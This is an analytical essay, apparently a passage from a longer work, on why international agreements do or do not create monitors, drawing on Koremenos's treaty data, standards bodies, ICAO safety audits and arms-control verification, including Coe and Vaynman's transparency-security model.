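The regressions also leave out power, which is another possible explanation. At least a dozen of the agreements on trade in farm goods are American sales or transfers of food to individual countries. A seller in that position can insist on reports whether or not the buyer has anything to hide. In her 2016 book, Koremenos finds that one-sided monitoring and punishment are common where the parties' power is unequal.

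### The results of 2016

The final analysis is in *Monitoring provisions*, the ninth chapter of Koremenos (2016). In the final sample, 60% of agreements call for monitoring. The figures for monetary agreements (none) and disarmament agreements (89%) are the same as in the draft. According to the chapter's summary, agreements are particularly likely to set up a system for collecting information when there is substantial uncertainty about behaviour, so the draft's first result still holds.

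According to the paper's summary, 63% of human rights agreements delegate monitoring to an existing international organisation, compared with 10% of economic ones. These percentages include only agreements that have monitoring. In the draft's data, 36% of all human rights agreements and 6% of all economic ones delegate monitoring this way.

The opening chapter describes the test of delegation, which examines how hidden behaviour and "incentives to defect" together affect whether states bring in a third party or rely solely on self-reporting. The draft uses "incentives to defect" for its group of four problems. Neither the opening chapter nor the summary of the ninth gives a separate result for enforcement or for distribution, so the published summaries don't settle the question the draft left open.

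The book revises the theory. According to a note in the opening chapter, two later chapters, including the one on monitoring, show that centralisation is not necessarily the answer to uncertainty about a partner's actions. This significantly corrects C1 and fits the draft's finding that hidden behaviour reliably leads to monitoring, but much less reliably to an outside monitor.

*The Continent of International Law* also separates monitoring, punishment and dispute resolution, and distinguishes internal from external delegated bodies. The opening chapter contrasts enforcement and distribution problems most clearly in its discussion of punishment. Koremenos expects central punishment provisions where states have a reason to defect, but not in agreements on technical standards. Confirming that expectation would not by itself confirm the prediction about inspectors.

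### Monitoring without an enforcement problem

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a hard case for the refined theory. Koremenos and Raustiala code it as having uncertainty about behaviour but no enforcement problem, and describe its purpose as setting norms. On that coding, states should want information but have little reason to create an outside monitor.

The parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still created a monitor, the Human Rights Committee. This body of independent experts examines the reports that governments submit, questions their representatives and publishes its conclusions. Under an optional protocol, it also considers complaints from individuals. It has no inspectors to send into prisons, and much of its evidence comes from others. But it is separate from the parties' governments and checks what they say, and the draft's definition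 of a delegated monitor includes bodies created by an agreement.

A defender of the theory could dispute the coding. A new democracy, for example, may join a human rights treaty to restrain future governments, which is a commitment problem and would make the Covenant fit the theory. But if researchers change a treaty's code after seeing that it has a committee, the theory can't fail the test. They would need to recode every human rights agreement by the same rule, without looking at its provisions, and run the test again.

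The number of parties is a better explanation for the committee. For a human rights agreement with hidden behaviour and none of the four other problems, the draft's coefficients give a predicted chance of a delegated monitor of about 15% with two parties, 48% with 35 (the number of ratifications the Covenant needed to enter into force) and 68% with 150. The committee therefore fits the statistical model fairly well, but because of the number of members rather than a temptation to cheat.

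The committee may also be meant to spread a norm, a purpose the theory doesn't consider. Examining governments in public helps do this even when no other state loses from a violation, because citizens learn what their government has promised and get an official finding to cite. A monitor with this purpose doesn't need to reassure the other parties that they can safely comply.

### Monitoring outside the treaty text

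COIL records the written terms of treaties, but states don't always write down what they intend to do. In a 2013 article, Koremenos compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provision, with the International Coffee Agreements of 1962 to 1989, which set out punishments in detail. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have incentives to defect, yet the lack of a punishment provision hasn't led to widespread non-cooperation. Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishment informal on purpose. A coder who looked only for a punishment clause would record no punishment for cheating, although states that cheat might expect sanctions or worse.

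States can leave monitoring informal too, as they usually do with satellites and seismic sensors. COIL therefore probably understates monitoring most where behaviour is easy to see from outside, which would exaggerate the contrast with hidden behaviour. This weakens the evidence that hidden behaviour leads to more monitoring overall, but it matters less for the claim about delegated monitoring, since a state that uses its own satellites isn't delegating.

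Campaign groups are another informal source of information. They have a formal role in only 10% of the human rights agreements and in none of the others. The opening chapter of Koremenos's book reports that their informal monitoring tends to add to formal monitoring, so it seems unlikely to explain why states leave monitors out of some treaties.

A new agreement may also rely on an older one. The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam argue that states design agreements in light of their existing agreements with each other, whereas COIL treats each one largely as a separate case. Koremenos and Raustiala cite an example from earlier research on the Baltic Sea. The Helsinki Commission, which oversees the agreement on pollution there, also reviewed whether states were carrying out commitments made through the International Maritime Organization. Someone who read only the maritime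 rules would not learn that the commission was monitoring compliance with them.

Prior agreements could bias the results in either direction. Partners with a long record of cooperation may trust each other enough to leave out a monitor despite a real temptation to cheat, which would make the effect of temptation look too small. Partners that already have an organisation with spare staff may also use it for problems that would not have justified creating a new one.

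### The agreements that states never made

Like any sample of treaties in force, COIL omits talks that collapsed over inspection, and the omission could distort its results considerably.

Suppose that states hold 100 negotiations on problems where cheating would be tempting and hidden. In 40 of them, the states accept an outside monitor and sign a treaty. In the other 60, at least one state refuses a monitor, and 44 of these negotiations collapse while 16 produce a treaty without one. A researcher who sampled the 56 signed treaties would find outside monitors in 71% of them, although states accepted one in only 40% of the negotiations. These numbers are invented, but a figure like the draft's could arise in the same way even if most negotiations on such problems included a state that refused a monitor.

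That would weaken the claim that states tend to create monitors when they face hidden cheating. But it would strengthen the claim that they often can't cooperate without one, because the missing treaties would be the ones that failed for lack of a monitor. We can't tell which claim is right from the signed treaties alone.

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* has an appendix on selection. According to the opening chapter, its examples include what more than 50 years of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba implies for data sets like hers. But the sensitivity analyses in the appendix's figures concern how long agreements last, and missing treaties could affect findings on monitoring quite differently. States can compromise on a number of years, while a government that fears for its military secrets may find no compromise on inspection acceptable.

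The University of Bamberg's *International Monitoring without Ratification*, a project by Monika Heupel and Koremenos, examines how international organisations monitor states that have not ratified the relevant treaty. In its three case studies, on the nuclear test ban, the UN human rights conventions and the convention against financing terrorism, it finds that states inside and outside the treaty both had an interest in such monitoring. A government can therefore accept some outside monitoring without ratifying the treaty, and a data set of ratified agreements would not record that.

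## Technical standards: agreements with little to inspect

The published analyses of COIL don't isolate distribution problems, so they can't show whether states that disagree only about which rule to adopt go without a monitor. Technical standards offer better evidence. Koremenos and colleagues think such standards pose no enforcement problem, and standards bodies have operated long enough for us to see what they check and what they don't.

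### Why nobody cheats on a telephone standard

As in the earlier example of two telephone networks, a state that departs from a shared standard on its own is worse off. It can't hide the departure for long, because calls across the border fail and callers at both ends notice. The loss grows with each country that adopts the standard, since the departing network loses contact with all of them.

Agreeing on a standard is harder, because somebody has to pay for the change. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the example of electrical plugs, which differ even among countries that use the same voltage. A common plug would help trade, and in some countries it would make sockets safer. But engineers haven't found a design that is just as safe and fits more than a few countries' outlets, so any common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually,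 new outlets throughout many countries. A country whose plug became the standard would avoid that expense, so each has reason to hold out for its own, and an inspector could not change that.

### Whose standard wins

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that disputes over global communications were mostly about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, rather than problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. On that frontier, no state can do better unless another does worse.

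In Krasner's account, national power settled these disputes, and it also affected whether states made international rules at all. They created no regime for radio broadcasting or for observing other countries from space, where power was lopsided and governments disagreed about basic principles. They did create regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, because no state could solve those problems alone. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and an international call needs a network at each end. The rules then changed as the balance of power changed.

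Büthe and Mattli agree that standard-setting is a contest, but they doubt that the most powerful state wins it. Their 2001–02 survey of manufacturing firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain received 1,385 responses. Most respondents in both the United States and Europe expected more standards to come from international bodies, but 93% of the Europeans and only 52% of the Americans agreed that standards should come mainly from those bodies. The United States and Europe have similar economic weight, so a theory based on power would not predict such a gap.

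They attribute this to how each side organises at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells firms about new proposals early and takes a single position to the international committees. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that make money by selling their own standards and share early information only with members. American firms therefore tend to learn of proposals late and take several different positions. They also reported more often than European firms that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did.

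A survey of opinions can't show who won each dispute, and fewer than a third of the firms approached replied. The comparison with accounting is stronger evidence. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), an article by Büthe and Mattli for The Regulatory Review, reports that American interests tend to prevail in international financial reporting standards, where American institutions are more unified than Europe's. Overall American power is the same in both fields, so it can't explain why American firms do well in one and badly in the other.

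Power may still have mattered more in Krasner's cases, where governments did the bargaining themselves. But both accounts suggest little need for inspectors, because the parties struggle over who writes the rule and neither account relies on a fear that the losers will secretly break it.

### What the standards bodies do

Büthe and Mattli estimate that two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce between 80% and 85% of international product standards. One national body represents each country. Thousands of working groups draft the standards, and ISO estimated in 2009 that about 50,000 people took part in its drafting alone. Small secretariats in Geneva coordinate the work so that there is only one ISO or IEC standard for any product.

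A proposal goes through five stages, each more detailed than the last. Committees don't reopen points they have settled unless members reject the whole draft. Members have to give technical reasons for an objection, or the others can overrule it. At the end, each country has one vote, and a standard needs more than a simple majority to pass. ISO or IEC then publishes it.

ISO's role mostly ends there. Its standards are voluntary until a government writes one into law or a customer writes one into a contract, and ISO doesn't certify that anyone follows them. Organisations that want proof hire outside auditors. Even the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has external auditors check its inspection office against an ISO standard for quality management, as ICAO (2025) told its member states. The IEC does a little more by running schemes through which countries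 accept each other's safety tests of electrical equipment.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, also does more drafting than checking. Its recommendations for telephone networks are voluntary, but its rules on radio frequencies are a binding treaty. ITU staff keep a register of who uses which frequency and check new entries against the rules. They check only paperwork, and the ITU has no inspectors to send to transmitters. A country that suffers interference usually traces the source and complains to the government responsible, with the ITU's help if necessary.

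A standards body can manage without inspectors even when governments are tempted to break the rules, as with radio frequencies. A government may well gain by using a neighbour's channel, but it can't do so secretly because the neighbour's reception suffers.

Governments also break with common standards openly. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. According to Büthe and Mattli, the standard was meant to protect Japan's new ski industry. Foreign firms were almost certain to notice, because it helped Japanese ski makers only by putting their rivals at a disadvantage. The WTO now requires its members to base such rules on international standards where possible, and it can rely on exporters to report violations.

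### Would a secret departure pay?

These cases suggest testing a proposed rule by asking whether a party would gain by secretly departing from it while the others keep it. A secret departure brings no punishment or loss of reputation, so the test considers only the effect of the departure itself. If the party would lose, as with telephone signals, nobody needs to look for departures. If it would gain, the next question is who could detect the departure.

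| Rule | What a secret departure would bring | Who would notice | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telephone signals** | Failed calls | Callers at both ends | None needed |
| **Radio frequencies** | A better channel at a neighbour's expense | The neighbour | Complaints between governments |
| **Gas stove safety** | Cheaper production | Few people before a leak | Product tests and certification |
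| **Airline safety oversight** | Lower public spending | Few people before a crash | International audits |

Similar committees can write the standards for stoves and telephones, but only the stove maker has a reason to cheat. Even so, stoves don't need an international inspector, because the importing country can test them when they arrive. An aircraft's safety is harder to check from abroad because it depends on maintenance, training and supervision in its home country, which passengers elsewhere can't judge by looking at the plane.

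The test works best when applied to each rule separately, because one treaty can contain both kinds of rule. The result also depends on the payoffs. A town that agreed to a common fire-hose connector but secretly kept its old hydrants would save the cost of replacing them but lose its neighbours' help in a large fire. Büthe and Mattli describe such a fire in Baltimore in the early 1900s, when crews from as far away as New York mostly had to stand by because their hoses didn't fit. A town that thought such a fire very unlikely to happen again might still prefer to save the money.

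### How airline safety came to have inspectors

The Chicago Convention of 1944 established ICAO, which sets standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. Each government applies them to its own airlines, and other governments largely accept its certificates. A government that doesn't follow a standard is supposed to notify ICAO, so the convention tolerates differences that are declared and relies on states to report them.

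Self-reporting is weak here because neglect saves money and is hard to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper oversight costs a government 10 a year and prevents accidents that would cost 14, with 6 falling on its own people and 8 on foreigners. Oversight is worth having overall, but this government would be 4 better off without it. If exposure would cost its airlines 20 in lost business, oversight becomes the better choice when the chance of exposure is above one in five.

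Crashes are so rare that accident records are a poor guide to whether a country is neglecting safety oversight. In 2025 there were 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures worldwide, according to ICAO. At that rate, a country whose airlines made 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about every 90 years. Even if its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would have one about every nine years. Detecting neglect sooner requires examining the oversight itself.

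Pressure to do so grew in the 1990s. At ICAO's 1992 assembly, members raised concerns that some states seemed unable to oversee safety, according to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* adds that accidents had been rising since the late 1980s and that officials expected growing traffic to make matters worse. The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities itself in 1992, and ICAO then tried voluntary assessments. In 1998 its assembly endorsed regular, mandatory audits of all 185 member states, which began in January 1999.

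The journalist Graham Warwick reported at the time that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. But ICAO's auditors can report a problem, not fine a government or ground an airline. Penalties come mainly from other governments, which can keep an airline out of their airspace. In *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security*, Aquilina (2024) was still asking what ICAO would need to enforce its standards.

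### What the auditors check and find

ICAO's auditors assess governments, not individual aircraft. In 2022–24 they used 790 questions about eight parts of a safety system, across areas such as licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The state has to supply the evidence, and ICAO records a deficiency if it is insufficient. Auditors can check laws and written procedures remotely, but they generally have to visit to see whether officials follow them.

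ICAO's results for the end of 2024 show why visits matter. The world averages cover the 159 states with data from 2014 to 2024.

| Average score (%) | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | Western and central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation law** | 73.9 | 78.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| **Detailed regulations** | 65.8 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| **Aviation authority** | 60.8 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
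| **Qualified staff** | 48.5 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| **Technical guidance** | 63.8 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| **Licensing and certification** | 69.4 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| **Continuing surveillance** | 58.6 | 63.1 | 76.8 | 48.5 |
| **Resolving safety problems** | 55.1 | 57.1 | 70.5 | 35.7 |

Western and central African states score about the same as European ones for their laws and regulations, but only half as high for resolving the problems they find, so an inspector who read only the legislation would miss most of the difference between the two regions.

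The overall world average rose from 62.47% to 68.67% over the decade. ICAO's paper for its 2025 assembly gives 67.71% for the same date, without explaining the difference. In July 2026 ICAO put the 2025 average at 69%. The three weak points were the same as before: resolving safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and continuing surveillance. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 2,862 deficiencies that auditors identified in 2025 and 985 that ICAO closed. Since August 2026 the auditors have also asked how governments oversee airlines' own safety management systems, and ICAO has trained them to tell whether people use a process or it exists only on paper.

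Self-reporting remains patchy even with audits. Over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from ICAO's standards, but the rest do not. No state complies fully with the standards, according to Schreckengast (2015).

ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states by the end of 2024. The six exceptions include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where inspections might be particularly useful but would also be particularly hard to carry out. Other governments can delay their audits. In 2025, states postponed seven audit activities, and ICAO completed only 20.

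ICAO publishes states' scores, and governments seem to care about them. When Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in 2026, its airports authority publicised the result, Omobola reported in the newspaper *Vanguard*. ICAO also names the states where it has made its most serious findings. At the end of 2024, nine of these findings were unresolved, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

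ICAO discloses less about its separate security audits, which cover protection against hijackers and bombers. These audits had 24 serious findings outstanding in 11 states. ICAO posted the findings on a secure website and did not name the states in its public paper. A public list of badly guarded airports would help an attacker. States asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits in 2022–24. ICAO doesn't say why, but the trade-off between transparency and security could be part of the reason.

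It is hard to establish whether the audits make flying safer. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. The actual number is much lower, but ICAO acknowledges that technology also improved over that period, and there is no comparable group of unaudited countries. In repeat audits, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits help, but it could equally be that states with poor first results had more room to improve, while others let standards slip once the auditors had left.

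### Does aviation confirm the theory?

Aviation fits the refined theory fairly well. States can gain by neglecting the standards, outsiders can't see the neglect, and states ended up with a central inspector. With telephone standards, states don't gain by departing from them and outsiders can see when they do, and the ITU doesn't inspect for departures. Both are called technical standards, so the label is little help in predicting whether an agreement will be monitored. Koremenos and colleagues wrote in 2001 that technical standards pose no enforcement problem, but ICAO had by then been running mandatory audits of compliance with its own technical standards for two years.

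The timing is harder to explain. Governments could also save money by neglecting oversight in 1944, yet they did without mandatory audits for more than half a century. Growing traffic and more accidents may have made neglect dangerous enough to change their minds. American pressure may also have mattered. Once the United States was judging foreign aviation authorities on its own, other governments may have preferred a neutral body that judged everyone, including the United States. Having 185 member states also strengthened the case for a central auditor, whatever their incentives.

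Many governments may also neglect oversight because they can't afford it or can't keep trained staff, rather than to gain at others' expense. The gap between European and African scores suggests that capacity matters a great deal. But inability is hard to separate from temptation, because a government that is short of money also gains the most by cutting its inspectors. Other countries need to know about the neglect in either case, but their response should depend on the cause. Training helps a government that lacks skills, while the threat of a flight ban works better on one that lacks the will. ICAO's audits serve both purposes, so their existence doesn't show that states created them mainly to catch cheats.

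This reasoning can also become circular. Anyone who knows that aviation has inspectors can go back and find an incentive to cheat, just as a coder could reclassify the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights after learning about its committee. The secret-departure test is useful only if people apply it before they look at how states monitor the agreement. Aviation would have passed the test in 1944, because a government could already cut back on oversight without other countries knowing. Someone applying it then would have correctly concluded that the rules gave states a reason to want inspection, but could not have inferred from it that inspectors would arrive 55 years after the treaty.

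## Arms control: treaties with inspectors, without them, and never signed

A government that secretly keeps banned weapons can gain far more than one that neglects airline safety, and it will work harder to hide the violation. The theory therefore predicts strong central inspectors for arms treaties. Eight of the nine disarmament agreements in COIL have some monitoring, but the best-known arms treaties differ widely in who carries it out.

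| Agreement | Gain from cheating | How visible cheating is | Parties | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | High | Partly hidden: large plants show, small ones may not | About 190 | IAEA |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)** | Moderate | Mostly hidden: ordinary chemical plants can make the ingredients | About 190 | Its own inspectorate |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Disputed | Almost entirely hidden | About 190 | None |
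| **SALT I (1972), on long-range missiles** | High | Visible: satellites can count missile silos | 2 | Each side's satellites |
| **INF Treaty (1987), on intermediate-range missiles** | High | Mostly hidden: the missiles are small and mobile | 2 | Mutual inspection and satellites |
| **New START (2010), on long-range nuclear weapons** | High | Mixed: satellites can count launchers but not warheads | 2 | Mutual inspection and satellites |

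The ratings for temptation and visibility are rough judgements. The number of parties can't explain why the first two treaties have inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none, because all three have about the same number.

### Treaties between two rivals

Cheating on the three treaties between Washington and Moscow was tempting, and in two cases at least partly hidden, so C1 and C4 predict centralisation. C3 predicts less centralisation because there were only two parties. Neither side used an outside inspector to verify compliance.

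The two-party treaties therefore fit C3, but they also fit an explanation based on power. The United States and the Soviet Union had the best satellites and plenty of trained staff, so they needed an agency less than almost any other pair of states would. A treaty between two poor rivals with no satellites would be a better test of C3.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 22 signatories, but they inspected one another instead of creating an inspectorate. All 22 belonged to either NATO or the Warsaw Pact, so the treaty still had only two sides. For C3, the number of opposing sides may matter more than the number of signatories.

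### When inspection reveals too much

Most arms races never produce a treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating, a common explanation, can't fully explain the lack of treaties, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look.

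In the model, State B could arm and State A wants to prevent it. Each year the two states divide benefits worth 1, such as control of disputed territory. A either makes B an offer or starts a costly conflict, which can be a war or an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to try to arm. If an attempt succeeds, everyone finds out and B can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, A detects it with probability *t*, which is higher when B is open.

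The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. Both states discount the future by a factor of *d* = 0.9, so the benefits are worth 10 in total. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.2 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 8.5 to B. Conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so 2 of the 10 is lost.

Without a deal, B would try to arm and A would start a conflict to stop it. Under a deal, A rewards B for not arming and starts a conflict if it catches B cheating. B's expected gain from one attempt, compared with being caught, is

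−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8.5 − 3) = 0.79

The most that A can offer B for complying is the 2 that conflict would waste. B forfeits this reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it, so B's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 2 = 0.36 + 1.44*t*

B complies if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires *t* to be about 0.30 or more. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies can meet it without B's help, the two states can make a deal with no inspections. If they can't, a deal requires B to allow inspections.

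Opening up creates a second requirement, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. Suppose that what inspectors learn raises the value of conflict to A from 5 to *W*. A could then exploit the information by attacking the next year, which is worth 0.9*W* today. B also has a way out, since it could expel the inspectors and arm openly. That is worth

−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.49

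A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by leaving. After the current year's benefits, 9 of the original 10 remain, so 0.9*W* + 3.49 can't exceed 9, which means *W* can't exceed about 6.1. If inspections would make A stronger than that, no division of the benefits would keep both states in the deal.

Suppose A, on its own, has a 10% chance of detecting an attempt. B can raise that chance by admitting inspectors, but each increase of 10 percentage points may also shift some of the value of conflict from B to A.

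| Value shifted to A per 10 points of detection | Lowest *t* that deters cheating | Highest *t* that is safe | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | No limit | Yes |
| **0.2** | 36% | 66% | Yes |
| **0.4** | 50% | 38% | No |

In the last row, A needs at least a 50% chance of detection, but anything above 38% would give it too much of an advantage, so no inspection is both informative enough and safe enough. The lowest useful *t* also rises down the table, because exposure leaves B weaker in a conflict and so gives B more to gain from arming.

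In the model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. B can make itself transparent enough to remove A's doubts, and both states avoid the losses of conflict. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed monitoring, by contrast, a strong temptation could make cooperation impossible. Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms, though they expect a modest rate of them to make no qualitative difference. They also ignore the cost of inspectors, which is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming.

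### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

The negotiations between the world wars are a good test of when agreements need inspectors, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon at about the same time. They agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one through ordinary sources. Spies might miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but it wouldn't matter much.

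The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have watched for both, as Allied officials had done in defeated Germany. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to know. If France had seen how weak Britain was, it would have had less faith in Britain's promise to help defend France.

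Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War is harder to interpret. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme, so thorough inspections would have revealed a great deal about how to reach him. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

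Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself and there would have been no war in 2003. That goes further than the evidence, because Washington wanted Saddam gone for several reasons, and some officials might have rejected any arrangement that left him in power.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory.

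Satellites could not reliably track the small mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited the most sensitive American factories. In the second round, the two sides agreed to give American inspectors access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the remaining risk acceptable.

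The new inspection methods clearly helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds. Soviet leaders now suspected that their generals opposed inspection to hide waste and incompetence. A leadership that wants better relations will probably worry less about what inspectors see, so the political change may have both eased Soviet concerns about inspection and led to the treaty.

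The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases are important but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments that don't want limits can also use secrecy as an excuse. The contrast between ships and aircraft is the best answer to this objection, because Britain accepted limits where nobody had to look inside its bases.

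### The missing biological inspectors

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and many weapons resemble civilian goods. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe study how this affects arms control, given that states don't want to give up the civilian uses. Dual use alone doesn't prevent agreement, since states have limited rockets, aircraft, naval vessels and the use of nuclear reactors, all of which have civilian counterparts.

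Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones; the harder this is, the more intrusive an inspection has to be. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces; the deeper the integration, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see. They compare modern weapons technologies on both properties and find the poorest prospects for agreement where military uses are hard to distinguish and integration is deep, because an inspection close enough to be useful would also reveal a lot of other information.

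Nuclear material is comparatively easy to inspect. The reactor running at Bushehr, in Iran, uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Biological work is much harder to inspect. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in the equipment it uses for vaccines, and it can start from a tiny sample, so finding no stockpile proves little. Inspectors would also need to visit drug companies with valuable trade secrets and military laboratories that work on defences against biological attack.

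These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and a party that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

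The lack of inspectors is still a puzzle for rational design. Both the original conjectures and the refined theory predict a central monitor for a treaty with hidden behaviour, about 190 parties and at least some temptation to cheat. Guzman's account fits the case better because it predicts no monitor where inspection would change behaviour little.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the parties refused inspections, but it does not easily explain why they signed. If states can't detect cheating from outside and can't safely let inspectors in, the model predicts no deal. The most likely explanation is that many governments in 1972 saw little military value in biological weapons, and states need little or no monitoring to give up a weapon that is barely worth having. The United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969.

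That assumption was wrong for at least one party. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention, then violated it by running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. States can evidently conclude a treaty without an inspector even when cheating is very hard to detect, but the convention failed to restrain one of its most powerful members for nearly two decades.

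The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that dual-use technology can be inspected. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watches states destroy their stocks and makes routine visits to chemical plants. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of another's territory, though none did in more than two decades. The inspected state is allowed to shield unrelated secrets during a visit. An army needs tonnes of chemical agent to fight a war, so inspectors have more to find than they would with biological weapons.

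### An inspector who can keep a secret

A central inspector can do more than serve many parties or provide a shared finding. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could reduce the transparency-security trade-off by inspecting thoroughly but telling the other states only whether the inspected state was complying. In the worked example, such an inspector could raise *t* while leaving A's prospects in a conflict almost unchanged.

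Both sides would have to trust the inspection agency. A might fear that the agency would conceal a violation, and B might fear that A's spies would infiltrate it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s.

A government may also know from a spy or an intercepted call that another state is cheating, but publishing the evidence could expose the source. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international agency can help if governments can give it their intelligence and it can act on that intelligence without revealing where it came from. A summary by PoliSciData reports that once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained wider access to sites after 1991, so better protection of intelligence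 may not be the only cause.

The rational-design conjectures leave out this argument for central inspectors. In them, a central body is useful mainly for spreading information, while Carnegie and Carson value its ability to withhold some.

States that supply intelligence to an agency gain influence over where it looks, and the material may be wrong or forged. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports criticism that the IAEA has no established process for showing such information to the accused state, which makes it hard for an innocent government to answer. At the OPCW and the test-ban organisation, a member state can make the allegation itself. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification.

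### What inspectors missed and what they found

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors long before 1991. At the time, the agency mostly checked the nuclear material that states declared. Iraq did its weapons work in places it hadn't declared, some of them close to buildings that inspectors visited regularly. It came very close to building a nuclear weapon, and neither the inspectors nor American intelligence saw how far it had got. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers. Even then, according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

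The failure before 1991 came largely from the inspectors' mandate, which covered only declared sites and left them almost no chance of catching a state that cheated elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports more of its activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and take environmental samples. Carnegie Moscow Center's *Uncovering the Undeclared* (2017) describes the agency's growing focus on undeclared activities since the 1990s. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol, so a government that is hiding such activities can stay out.

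Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. But inspectors kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after the country joined.

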